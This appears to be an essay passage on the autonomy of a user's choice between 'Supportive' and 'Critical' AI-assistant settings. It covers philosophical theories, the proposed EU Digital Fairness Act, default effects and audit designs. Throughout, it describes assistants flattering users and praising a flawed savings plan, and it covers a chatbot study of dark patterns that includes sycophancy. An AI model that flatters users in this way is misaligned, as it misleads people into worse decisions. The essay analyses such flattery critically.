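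An example from Kiener suggests that steering someone with good intentions can still invalidate their choice. A woman who believes many conspiracy theories refuses a vaccine. Her doctor asks whether the propaganda against vaccines could be a Russian or Chinese attempt to weaken Americans' health. In one version, the question makes her see that her way of thinking can support almost any conclusion, so she gives up the theories and agrees to the vaccine. In the other, she adopts the new theory, the doctor encourages it, and she agrees for that reason. Kiener considers her consent valid in the first version and void in the second, although the vaccine is good for her in both. He rejects the view that a patient's best interests, judged by an objective medical standard, can justify the second approach.

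On the settings screen, a false claim that most users prefer Critical would be like encouraging the new theory. A notice reading "We start you on Critical because people on it make fewer mistakes they regret" would, if true, be closer to the first version, because it gives the user a reason to weigh. A company that hid Supportive three menus deep would be obstructing people's choices even if their decisions turned out much better.

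The company also has to know what is good for its users. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, notes that anyone who treats certain choices as mistakes to be corrected needs a standard for what is correct. "Better decisions" is one standard, but it would suit the café user more than the person with stage fright who has ten minutes before a presentation. A doctor can find out what a patient cares about before recommending anything, but a company showing its first screen to a new user knows only what suits people on average.

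Still, a challenging default has one advantage that doesn't depend on the company's motives. Users who dislike criticism will usually notice it in the first conversation and can switch, while those who would benefit from it may not notice for months that it is missing. On Scanlon's account, the freedom to switch is worth more when people can tell that they might want to use it, so a user on a Critical default had a better opportunity to switch than one on a Supportive default. However, a distressed person could be hurt in that first conversation, and some users might leave the product without ever looking for a setting.

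Steering users toward challenge can therefore make their choice invalid in the same ways as steering them toward agreement, by deceiving them or hiding an option. If the company is open about the steering and keeps Supportive easy to select, the choice is about as valid as it would be if Supportive were the default and the company were equally open about that, and the user probably has less to complain about.

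### Void, wrongful or uninformative

People who object to a steered choice may mean that it is invalid, that the company did wrong in obtaining it, or that it is weak evidence of what the user wants. One of these objections can apply when the others don't.

| What happened | Is the choice valid? | Did the company do wrong? | Does the choice show what she wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She taps Supportive only because of a false claim | No | Yes | No |
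| She sees the false claim but would have tapped Supportive anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the company can't tell |
| She never finds Critical, which the company has buried | No | Yes | No |
| She keeps a visible default out of inertia | Probably, where little is at stake | Depends on why it chose the default and what it owes her | No |
| She tries both settings for a month and then picks Supportive from a plain screen | Yes | No | Yes |

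If the user's choice is invalid, the company can't defend a reply by saying she chose the setting. It has to justify the reply as if it had assigned her the setting itself. It can sometimes do this, because not everything requires consent. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but nobody needs special permission to answer a question in a friendly tone. The company can therefore defend a cheerful, accurate reply as good help. It can't defend the praise of the café plan this way, because without her choice the praise is just bad advice.

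If the choice is valid but the company did wrong, "you chose this" is a defence against the complaint that the company imposed the setting, but not against the complaint that it lied. The user who would have tapped Supportive anyway can make only the second complaint. The company should correct the false claim and perhaps answer to a regulator for it, but it has no reason to take her off a setting she wants.

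If the choice is valid but uninformative, the company may act on it for the person who made it but shouldn't infer from it what users prefer. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* describes a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned that instead. His refusal is absurd, since she did order the salad. The restaurant would also be wrong to conclude from her order that she prefers salad to steak, and to take steak off the menu. A company makes that mistake if it preselects Supportive, sees that 80 per cent of users have it, and trains its next model to be more agreeable in the belief that users want this.

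## Which theory of autonomy should judge the settings screen?

A company can't avoid the dispute about what autonomy is by letting each user choose how the assistant treats her. Her choice settles how it should treat her only if she made that choice freely, and deciding whether she did requires a view of what autonomy is.

Asking the user to choose the theory as well would not help. Suppose a second screen showed the question "How should we check that you chose freely?" with the buttons "Take my word for it (recommended)" and "Look at what influenced me". Anyone who doubted that the user chose freely on the first screen could doubt the second choice for the same reasons. Asking the assistant would not help either, because its answer would probably depend on the setting. If the café user asks whether she really chose Supportive, an assistant on that setting will tend to reassure her, while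 one on Critical would probably mention the label.

Philosophers know this problem in two forms. The first threatens theories that explain autonomy as a person endorsing her own desires. A hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire, so the endorsement needs a test too, and so does each judgment used to test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an infinite regress. The second form arises for John Rawls's political liberalism. Rawls hopes that citizens with very different moral outlooks can each accept the same principles of justice for their own reasons, but their consensus is legitimate only if they affirm it freely, competently and with adequate information. His theory therefore presupposes autonomy, although he tries not to rest the theory on any deep account of the person. A menu of autonomy settings has the same structure, though neither argument is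 about products.

At least one proposal for AI faces the same difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends limiting what a system does according to people's meta-preferences, which include their views on how far the system may change what they want. That would protect the café user if the assistant had not influenced those views. But if three weeks of praise have also made her more willing to let it influence her, the limit now allows it more influence.

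Testing each theory against clear cases may not show which one is right because, as Khader (2020) points out, feminist theorists disagree about the cases themselves, such as that of the wife who endorses her own submission. Some theorists reject a theory for implying a verdict that others accept.

### One contented user under four kinds of theory

In her third week, the café user has not yet spent any of her savings. She chose "Supportive (recommended)" because she took the label as advice. She doesn't know that the company added the label because people on that setting return more often. The "Critical" setting was beside it and is still one tap away, but she likes the assistant and doesn't want to change it. The philosophers below don't discuss such a case, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

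For Frankfurt, she is autonomous in this respect if she wants the encouragement and wholeheartedly wants it to move her. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appeals to a person's satisfaction with her motives, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". She seems to pass this test. The label, the company's motive and what she would have tapped on another screen make no difference, because they belong to the past and he judges her will as it is now. An agreeable assistant also makes the test easier to pass, since it gives her little to feel restless about.

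*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's structural answer to the regress with a procedural one, which Gerald Dworkin and Christman share. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also sets conditions on the process by which a person comes to identify with her motives. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin's later wording, that influences must not make this process "in some way alien to the individual". The label caused the café user's tap, but it may have had little to do with her liking for encouragement. The assistant's replies are more suspect, because if it keeps telling her that visionaries ignore their critics, it is shaping the standards by which she approves of it. But a friend might do the same, and we can't say whether the assistant's influence is alien without already having the theory of autonomy we were looking for. Vice also argues that some people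 meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still aren't autonomous.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks how a person would feel about a trait if she knew how it came about. He imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. Disliking the history isn't enough to raise that doubt, since a person can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out. The café user might learn why the company recommended Supportive, feel annoyed with the company, and still be glad of the encouragement. She would then pass Christman's test, but she would fail it if her liking for the encouragement now felt foreign to her and she wanted to be rid of it.

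Christman also excludes reflection under influences that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room for questions. An agreeable assistant is a much milder influence. But if the user reflects by talking with it, and it tells her she has every reason to be happy with her choice, her conclusion is hardly independent of the influence she is trying to judge.

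*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn, 2015) proposes that a preference is authentic only if it has no covert explanation. If an explanation is covert whenever the person doesn't know it, the café user's preference is inauthentic, even if learning the explanation wouldn't bother her. If an explanation is covert only when the influence has to stay hidden to work, her preference may be authentic, since telling people about a default seems to do little to weaken its effect.

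Strong substantive theories rule out a preference for subservience, but the café user's wish for encouragement from a chatbot falls well short of that. Benson's early work and Stoljar's fit her case better. Catriona Mackenzie's chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* groups them as "normative competence" views. On Benson's version, an autonomous person must be able to recognize and apply the right standards for her decision. One of his examples is a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards. The café user needs to understand what makes advice good. She passes if she wants encouragement even though she knows a good adviser would look for flaws, but she fails, however happy she is, if she has come to think that good advice is whatever makes her feel capable. The company's motive is irrelevant,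 because she would also fail if her friends had taught her to think so.

The user is more likely to count as autonomous under Benson's later theory, which requires her to regard herself as competent to answer for what she does. Three weeks of praise will have strengthened that belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar objects that the student could meet this condition too, by confidently defending her beauty treatments. Carolyn McLeod avoids the problem by requiring that a person's self-trust be justified. On McLeod's view, flattery can reduce autonomy because it may lead the user to trust her business sense more than she should.

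Oshana's theory depends least on how the user feels. She writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". She considers a newly released prisoner who would rather go back autonomous as long as he is actually free and mentally competent. The café user can change the setting, ask a friend or leave the product, so she is most likely autonomous by this standard, and the label hardly matters. Oshana would worry more about someone who checks every financial decision with the assistant and has nobody else to ask.

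Mackenzie thinks Oshana's position is too strong, because some people under severe oppression still make plans and hold commitments of their own. She divides autonomy into three dimensions: self-determination, which needs freedom and opportunities; self-governance, which needs competence and authentic motives; and self-authorization, which means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. A person can also have more autonomy in one decision or area of life than in another. The café user might be autonomous when she taps the button and less so when she manages her money. This account describes her better than simply calling her autonomous or not, but someone still has to decide which dimension matters when she complains. Mackenzie also says that distinguishing the dimensions doesn't settle the disputes about each one.

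The table shows which facts could change the verdict on the café user. (Dworkin's column would depend on the meaning of "alien".)

| Fact | Frankfurt | Christman | Benson (early) and Stoljar | Oshana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company recommends Supportive to bring people back | No effect | Matters if learning it would make her disown her preference | No effect | No effect |
| Without the label she would have tapped Critical | No effect | Matters on the same condition | No effect | No effect |
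| The assistant has changed her idea of good advice | No effect | Matters if it distorts her reflection | Matters if she can no longer recognize good advice | No direct effect |
| The company removes Critical | No effect | Matters if she comes to want it | No direct effect | Matters, a little |
| She has nobody else to ask about money | No effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | Matters a lot |

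Complaints about steering mostly concern the facts in the first two rows, and Christman's is the only theory in the table whose verdict depends on them. His theory also lets the user make the final judgment, which suits a policy of letting people choose. If we had to judge the screen by a single theory, his would be the strongest candidate. A company could approximate his test by telling a random sample of contented users exactly why it recommended Supportive and asking whether they still regard the preference as their own. Counting how many of them switch would not be enough, because some would keep the setting out of inertia. But choosing Christman's theory means siding against Oshana and the early Benson, who could reply that a user may accept the full explanation because of what the assistant has done to her.

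### A short list of shared conditions

Theorists who disagree about the contented user might still agree that a screen is fair only if the company doesn't deceive her, she has real alternatives, and she can easily change her mind. These conditions are adapted from an idea in the literature. Uma Narayan counts a normal adult's choice as autonomous if the person has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this thin conception may be acceptable for questions about paternalism or how a state treats its citizens. Mackenzie likewise expects liberal, democratic and feminist theorists to agree that people need freedom from coercion, manipulation and exploitation.

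Frankfurt's theory requires none of these conditions, so the claim must be that no theorist would object if a company met them. Even this modest list might change what companies do, judging by their privacy settings. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), an audit of 30 AI products, found that only 40 per cent of the privacy settings and actions had a documented default. Users can't easily decide whether to change a setting if they can't find out what it is currently set to.

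Theorists who agree on the wording of the list can still disagree about what it means. Mackenzie notes that people who all oppose exploitation still argue about whether a market in body parts is exploitative. On the café user's screen, "(recommended)" is literally true, since the company does recommend Supportive, but on Susser and his colleagues' view the label hides an influence from her. The two buttons are real alternatives for someone who wants praise or criticism, but not for someone who wants an adviser both kind and frank. Changing the setting takes one tap, but an agreeable assistant gives her little reason to think of doing so. Settling each of these disputes requires the full theories. The list is enough to condemn the false claim and the buried option, though hardly anyone needed a theory of autonomy to do that.

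### A standard set by public rules

A legislature could set the standard instead of the company. The company would no longer judge a screen it designed and profits from, and people who disliked the standard could argue and vote against it. This resembles Jürgen Habermas's view, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that principles of justice become legitimate when citizens actually support them in open discussion.

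Lawmakers would face the same disagreement as philosophers, however. According to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), European regulations often refer to autonomy without an agreed, precise definition. The same circularity also arises in lawmaking, because citizens' support for a rule makes it legitimate only if they gave that support freely. Public rules are still an improvement, since people can see and contest them in a way they can't contest a company's choice of label.

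A more serious worry is that a demanding standard would let officials overrule contented people. Suppose a regulator adopted McLeod's requirement of justified self-trust and let people keep Supportive only if they could show a realistic idea of their own abilities. The café user might benefit, but the person in Caddy's article who recognizes the flattery and likes it anyway would have to pass a test to keep it. Several theorists object that it is disrespectful to tell a competent woman who endorses her own way of life that she isn't autonomous. Others reply that the judgment alone, without any interference, isn't disrespectful. Christman holds that you may often be wrong about what moves you and what is good for you, but that you should "always get to speak for yourself" on such matters.

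This objection counts strongly against taking Supportive away from people, but only weakly against restricting what the company may say in its own defence. A regulator can rule that a steered choice of setting doesn't justify the assistant's bad advice and still let the user keep the setting she likes. The regulator could also require only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls basic autonomy, which most adults have, rather than an ideal that few or none may reach. That standard would overrule few users, but the café user's screen might also pass it.

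### A compromise without a neutral foundation

Perhaps configurability doesn't need a theory of autonomy, because it is only a compromise that the company and users with different aims can all accept. Political philosophers call this a modus vivendi, an arrangement that the parties accept because it serves their interests, not because they agree that it is right. If nobody claims that the menu is neutral, there is no need to prove that it is, which removes the circularity.

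Christman objects to founding a state on this kind of bargain because people stay committed to it only while it serves their interests and the balance of power that produced it lasts. The same is true of assistants. Subscribers who protested together got GPT-4o back, while the person who asked Microsoft to restore Real Talk had little to bargain with. Newcomers who follow whatever default they meet, 60 of every 100 users in the earlier example, don't bargain at all. Research on socially assistive technology suggests why this matters even to people who are happy with what they have. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) found that similar arrangements could feel empowering or oppressive depending on whether users had meaningful authority over the terms. The café user has no say in which settings she can choose from.

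A defender could answer that states may do no better. Some critics of political liberalism suspect that citizens with conflicting worldviews could affirm the value of autonomy only as a modus vivendi, and it would be odd to demand firmer foundations for a chatbot's menu than for a constitution. That is a fair defence of having a menu, but it doesn't give the company an answer to the café user. A bargain that suits most people doesn't justify making her in particular bear the consequences of bad advice. To answer her, the company would have to defend the terms on which it offered her the choice, rather than treat "you chose this" as the end of the argument.

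## Rules and designs meant to protect the choice

Companies could more easily defend the terms on which they offered a choice if a law defined which terms are fair. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would do this for consumer markets in general. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could still amend or reject it, and companies would have 12 months to prepare once it entered into force. As it stands, the proposal would probably ban the worst screens described so far but allow a preselected Supportive button.

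### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The act would replace a 2005 directive that, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, predates the attention economy and subscription-based digital services. Article 10 of the act would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which the Amsterdam court applied to Meta. Article 25 covers only online platforms, but Article 10 would cover any business with an online interface, including the maker of a chat assistant. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

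The company could answer that choosing between two free settings isn't economic behavior. However, the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A regulator could therefore argue that a screen which steers people to the setting that brings them back distorts such a decision. The argument is a little stretched, because the café user decides how the assistant will treat her before she decides whether to keep using it. A false label would be easier to challenge, since Article 10 explicitly mentions deception.

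An annex lists ten practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to prove harm each time. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a draft that journalists saw before publication, lists all ten, though the final wording may differ. Five concern difficult cancellation, hidden prices or renewal terms, scarcity pressure at checkout, confusing double negatives, and fake notifications that someone has contacted the user. The other five resemble designs that a company might use on the café user.

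| Design | Closest practice on the list | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Most users prefer this", when they don't | False claims about a product's supply or popularity | Banned, if a setting counts as a product |
| "No thanks, I don't need encouragement" | Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Banned |
| Fortnightly prompts to leave Critical | Repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision | Banned |
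| Critical hidden three menus deep | Falsely implying that there is no alternative | Unclear, but Article 10 may apply |
| Supportive preselected | Pre-ticked options that add goods to an order | Allowed, because it adds nothing to an order |

A silent reset is not on the list either. Article 10 might still cover it, because the draft's dark patterns include tricks that opt people in to settings without their knowledge, according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026).

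A list of banned practices is quick to enforce but fairly easy to sidestep. A company that can no longer write "Most users prefer this" can write "Loved by millions", which may be true and has much the same effect. The Commission could add new practices to the list without a new law, but designers would always come up with others first. Until a practice was added, regulators would have to rely on Article 10 and prove each case.

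### An off switch instead of a different default

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row and "certain AI interactions", according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. 东方财富网 describes the AI features as ones that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. Companies would mainly have to give adults a way to switch such features off. The Next Web (2026) reports that this duty would apply if a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. A team therefore couldn't avoid the duty by failing to examine why one screen did best in testing. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this act and a related proposal on children are the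 first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, proposes a stricter rule in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). Features that encourage people to spend time or money would start switched off and come on only when a user explicitly asks. The Commission considered a similar rule for attention-maximizing features. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, reports that the Commission rejected it in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers.

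Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept, because people can enjoy a service without wanting its maker to keep testing ways to keep them using it. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations on consumer law are not typical users. A more practical worry is that companies would make off switches tiresome to use, as they did with cookie banners. People would then blame the EU, and politicians would offer to simplify the law.

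Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, defended the act as giving consumers "more choice and control", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). An off switch suits that aim because it lets people who like a feature keep it. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) also supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). The Commission estimates that the act would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, and cost businesses €678 million. These totals cover every rule in the act, so they don't show whether an off switch works as well as a different default.

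For assistants, the Commission has a better argument than disruption, because an assistant with Supportive switched off still has to answer in some manner, whereas a video app without autoplay stops when the video ends. Noncommittal answers may not be neutral, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tended to read neutral replies as tacit approval. Lawmakers who wanted agreement off by default would have to say what should replace it.

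### Whether an agreeable setting would count

An ordinary Supportive setting probably wouldn't fall under Article 17. In the invented example it brought people back on 12 days a month instead of 11, which nobody would call compulsive. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that the whole category lacks clinical evidence and that "excessive" use could describe books and television too. The objection is stronger against agreement than against autoplay, since people agree with each other in every ordinary conversation. (A legislature doesn't need a medical diagnosis to give people a switch, however.)

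Supportive would be more likely to count if it did more than agree, such as telling the café user it had missed her or asking her to stay when she said good night. Either would simulate a relationship to keep her talking. A regulator might also cite the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people became nearly as inclined to take problems to an agreeing chatbot as to friends and family.

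If a regulator did decide that Article 17 covers the Supportive setting, the company would have to give the café user an off switch, and it could claim that the Critical button is one. A screen with Supportive preselected and Critical beside it might fully satisfy the article, even though 60 of every 100 users in the earlier example take whichever setting the company preselects. The company could then say both that the user chose the setting and that it complied with European law. Domínguez de Olazábal sees the same danger and wants the text to make clear whether a feature can be unlawful manipulation even when it has an off switch.

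An off switch therefore helps people who already know they want to leave a setting. Hiding the switch would be risky for a company, because Article 29 would ban any interface design that undermines the new rules, but the company could put it in plain view and count on few people using it.

### Making everyone choose

If nothing is preselected, the café user has to tap one of the buttons before she can go on. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied this kind of choice at a large American company. New employees there once had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. Later the company stopped requiring an answer, and employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Three months after starting work, 69 per cent of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of those hired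 later. The later group took about two and a half years to catch up.

The two groups joined the company at different times, so this was not a randomized experiment, but a gap of 28 points is hard to explain by differences in who was hired. The gap also shows that people who keep a default may not want it. Many of the later employees would presumably have joined the plan if they had had to choose.

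Carroll and colleagues also modeled when each approach works best. Active choice works well when people put decisions off and differ widely in what they want, as users of an assistant do. A well-chosen default works better when people don't understand the decision, which is also true of these users, at least on their first day. The employees had a month to think and could ask a colleague, while the café user has about a minute and wants to get to her question.

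Active choice stops a company from gaining users through inertia, and it removes the advice that a preselected button implies. The company can still influence the choice through the options' names, labels and order. In the first invented example, in which nothing was preselected, adding "(recommended)" raised the share of people who tapped Supportive from 50 to 90 per cent. A company could also add a small "Decide later" link that leads to Supportive, which would make Supportive the default for anyone who puts off choosing.

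The Digital Fairness Act would require users to choose one kind of AI setting themselves. Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer, for example by reordering household supplies. According to the law firm William Fry in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), people would have to say on first use whether they want to approve every contract, none, or only some, based on criteria such as a maximum price. They could change their answer at any time. William Fry calls this an autonomy setting, but it controls how far the software acts alone, not how far it defers to the user's judgment.

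Article 26 also limits what the user's choice can authorize. If the provider is paid for suggesting a contract, or has some other conflict of interest with the merchant, the software must disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user chose. Under a similar rule for advice, the café user's tap would set the assistant's tone, but the assistant would still have to ask whether she wanted to hear the main risk before it praised a plan for her savings. Such a rule would be harder to write, because an inspector can find a sales commission in the accounts, while a company that depends on active days has a mild conflict of interest in every conversation. If the assistant asked its question before every answer, people would soon stop reading it.

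### Protective defaults and the lesson of overdrafts

A regulator could instead require a default that protects people and leave them free to switch. European policy already leans this way for children. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* summarizes recommendations to turn off autoplay, push notifications and communication streaks for them by default, and to put safeguards around AI chatbots on online platforms. For adults using an assistant, the protective default might be Critical, or a manner that is warm but always mentions serious risks. (Steering people toward challenge raises its own questions of validity, but an open default with an easy way out answers most of them.)

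American banks have shown how such a default can fail. Since 2010, a federal rule has barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases unless the customer has agreed to the service. If the customer does nothing, the bank must either decline the payment or cover it for free. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the legal scholar Lauren Willis describes how banks asked customers to agree at the counter, by post, by telephone and online, and presented the service as protection that customers were about to lose. Some people signed up because they wrongly believed they would be charged a fee if their card was declined, and others because they wanted the messages to stop. Those who overdrew most often, and so would pay the most in fees, were especially likely to sign up.

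Willis compares this with automatic enrolment in pensions, where people keep the default partly because their employer has little reason to talk them out of it. Willis argues that defaults tend to fail when companies oppose them and have access to the customer, and when customers find the decision confusing and don't know what they want. All of these conditions would hold for an AI company that earns more from Supportive, and it has better access than any bank because it talks to its customers every day.

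Making Critical the default would keep users who never change the setting off Supportive, but the company could still prompt them to try something friendlier. The blacklist bans repeated requests to reverse a decision, but people who stayed on Critical out of inertia never made one, so the ban might not protect the people the default was meant for. The company could also make Critical unpleasant. If the assistant objected to a shopping list as sternly as to a business plan, most people would switch within a day, and the company could truthfully report that users had rejected Critical.

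Willis concludes that defaults which companies oppose need support from rules about the product itself, which for overdrafts could mean a limit on fees. For AI assistants, a rule might require the assistant to mention a serious risk to someone's health or savings under every setting, however gently. This wouldn't stop companies from steering users toward a setting, but it would make the steering much less harmful. A company could get around the rule by adding a line of small print to every answer, so an inspector would have to check whether users notice the warning as well as whether it appears.

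### Trials, reminders and settings that last

A newcomer who can't tell what "Supportive" and "Critical" mean could try both before choosing. The assistant might answer her first real question once under each setting, then ask which she wants. She could then judge the settings by what they do rather than by names that may be vague or flattering.

But a trial mostly shows her which answer is more pleasant. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of participants preferred the agreeing chatbot after trying all three. OpenAI also learned from GPT-4o the risk of relying on users' choices between pairs of answers. A company could also bias the trial by using a question about nerves before a presentation, where people usually need support, or by making the critical answer rude. A fairer trial would include a plan with a known flaw and show her afterwards which answer had mentioned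 it.

Reminding users of their setting some weeks after they choose it works against inertia and inexperience, and the reminder would be more informative if it used their own conversations. After three weeks, the assistant could show the café user what Critical would have said about her plan and ask whether she wants answers like that in future. She might still keep Supportive after reading the objections, but she would know what she was turning down. The company could weaken the reminder by sending it just after a happy conversation or only to people on Critical. A rule could prevent this by requiring the same message on the same schedule for everyone.

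Settings should also last, as the Amsterdam court ordered for Meta's feeds. If Critical stays selected until the user changes it, the company can't undo her choice with a silent reset. It could still change how the assistant behaves under Critical without changing anything in the menu. A new model might be gentler under Critical than the old one, or an old request for encouragement in the assistant's memory might soften its replies, as can happen with ChatGPT's styles. Detecting such changes would require someone to test each setting with the same flawed plans after every update and publish how many of the flaws the assistant mentioned.

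### Warnings during a conversation

None of these designs deals with an assistant that steers people while it talks to them. In *AI Watchdog* (August 2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues tested a separate program that reads a conversation as it happens and warns the user about dark patterns. The program, which appears on the screen as an animated dog, uses a classifier model to check each of the chatbot's messages for five patterns: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, pretending to have human feelings or experiences, altering content without making this clear, and harmful guidance.

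The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone planned a trip and did research for a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at set points. One group had no help. Two groups received a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and two received a warning each time the program detected one. In each pair, one group only had to read the briefing or warnings, while the other had to respond to them before continuing.

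Without help, people followed 71.7 per cent of the recommendations that contained a dark pattern. Simple warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 per cent, the only significant improvement. People who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0 per cent, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. The briefings had no significant effect, so a lesson about flattery on the onboarding screen would probably do little for the café user three weeks later. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

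The warnings worked, but they did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Although participants could flag suspicious messages, 80 per cent never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. Sycophancy was especially hard to spot. Across the study, people flagged it 4 per cent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any pattern. A setting that relies on users noticing flattery and then going to the menu therefore depends on something few of them do.

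This evidence concerns a real AI product more directly than the studies of pensions and overdrafts, but it isn't about settings. The tasks were short, and nobody had a favourite plan at stake. The study measured how often people followed steered advice, not how good their decisions were, and even with the most effective warnings they followed more than half of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, although varying its appearance slows the decline. An assistant on Supportive might set off the dog many times a day, and the café user would either stop looking at it or switch it off. If she had knowingly chosen encouragement, she would be right to find it annoying.

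Warnings of this kind could stop conversational steering that a settings rule misses, such as an assistant praising her progress when she asks it to be tougher. How well they work depends on who runs the program. AI Watchdog runs in a web browser and is independent of the chatbot. A company could refuse to let such programs read conversations in its phone app and offer its own warnings instead. The company would then be judging its own assistant's flattery, and it could design the warnings like ChatGPT's break reminder, which has a large black button for carrying on.

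### An audit that randomises the screen

A company can formally comply with any of these requirements while its users keep the same settings as before. An independent audit could measure which settings users end up with. The auditor would have the company show different onboarding screens to randomly chosen new users, then publish how many people had each setting after a day, a month and three months, and how many had switched. The auditor would vary the default and the wording separately. One set of screens would use the company's own labels, and the other would use the auditor's plain descriptions, such as "mostly encourages you" and "looks for problems first".

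The table shows invented results, as the percentage of users who have Supportive after a month.

| Default | Auditor's plain wording | Company's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 80 | 92 |
| None | 50 | 75 |
| Critical | 20 | 45 |

If the company uses the screen at the top right of the table, 92 per cent of its users have Supportive, whereas 50 per cent would on a plain screen without a default. At least 42 of every 100 users therefore have that setting because of the design, so the company can't tell all its users "you chose this" with much confidence. That reply would be quite convincing if every figure in the table were between 70 and 75. An audit of all six screens would need fewer than 10,000 people, because about 1,600 users per screen give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference.

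The plain wording matters because the consistent-chooser formula corrects for the default but not for the label. The formula gives support for agreement as 20 / (20 + 20), or 50 per cent, with the auditor's wording, and 45 / (45 + 8), or 85 per cent, with the company's. A company that published only the results from its own wording would appear to show that a large majority of its users prefer Supportive.

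Switching rates can't show whether a setting is good for the people who have it. But random assignment allows the auditor to find out something about the users who follow the default, whose interests are otherwise so hard to discover. Suppose the auditor asks everyone with a plan like the café user's to name its biggest risk. On the plain screens, 30 per cent can do so if they started with Supportive preselected, compared with 42 per cent if they started with Critical. The two defaults put 80 and 20 per cent of users on Supportive, so they changed the setting of 60 users in every 100. If the default affects people's answers only through the setting, those 60 account for the whole gap:

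*effect on followers = difference in outcome / difference in share on the setting = 12 / 60 = 20 percentage points*

Critical would then have made the followers 20 points more likely to know the main risk in their plans. This estimate assumes that nobody rejects a setting because it is the default. It is also an average, so it could hide people whom the criticism only discouraged. The auditor also has to choose which outcome to measure. Asking users whether they are satisfied or have regrets would favour Supportive, because its users may not yet have found out what they missed.

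The audit would also compare only the settings on offer, so it couldn't show that many people would have preferred an assistant both kind and frank. It would detect steering in conversation only as a drift in users' settings over time. Suppose that, among users who started on Critical, the share on Supportive rose from 15 per cent after a day to 45 per cent after three months. The assistant might be talking people out of Critical, or they might dislike it, and the auditor would have to read conversations to find out. Some distressed newcomers would also start on Critical by chance, so the screen should let everyone switch immediately, and the audit should exclude children.

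A company could game a single audit by showing users a restrained design during the audit and changing it a month later. It could also make many changes, each too small to attract attention. An auditor could counter both tactics by permanently keeping one in every hundred new users on the same plain screen. The difference between the settings those users choose and the settings everyone else chooses would show the total effect of the company's design. The auditor would also know which screen each user was supposed to see, which Bits of Freedom could not know when it checked Meta's apps.
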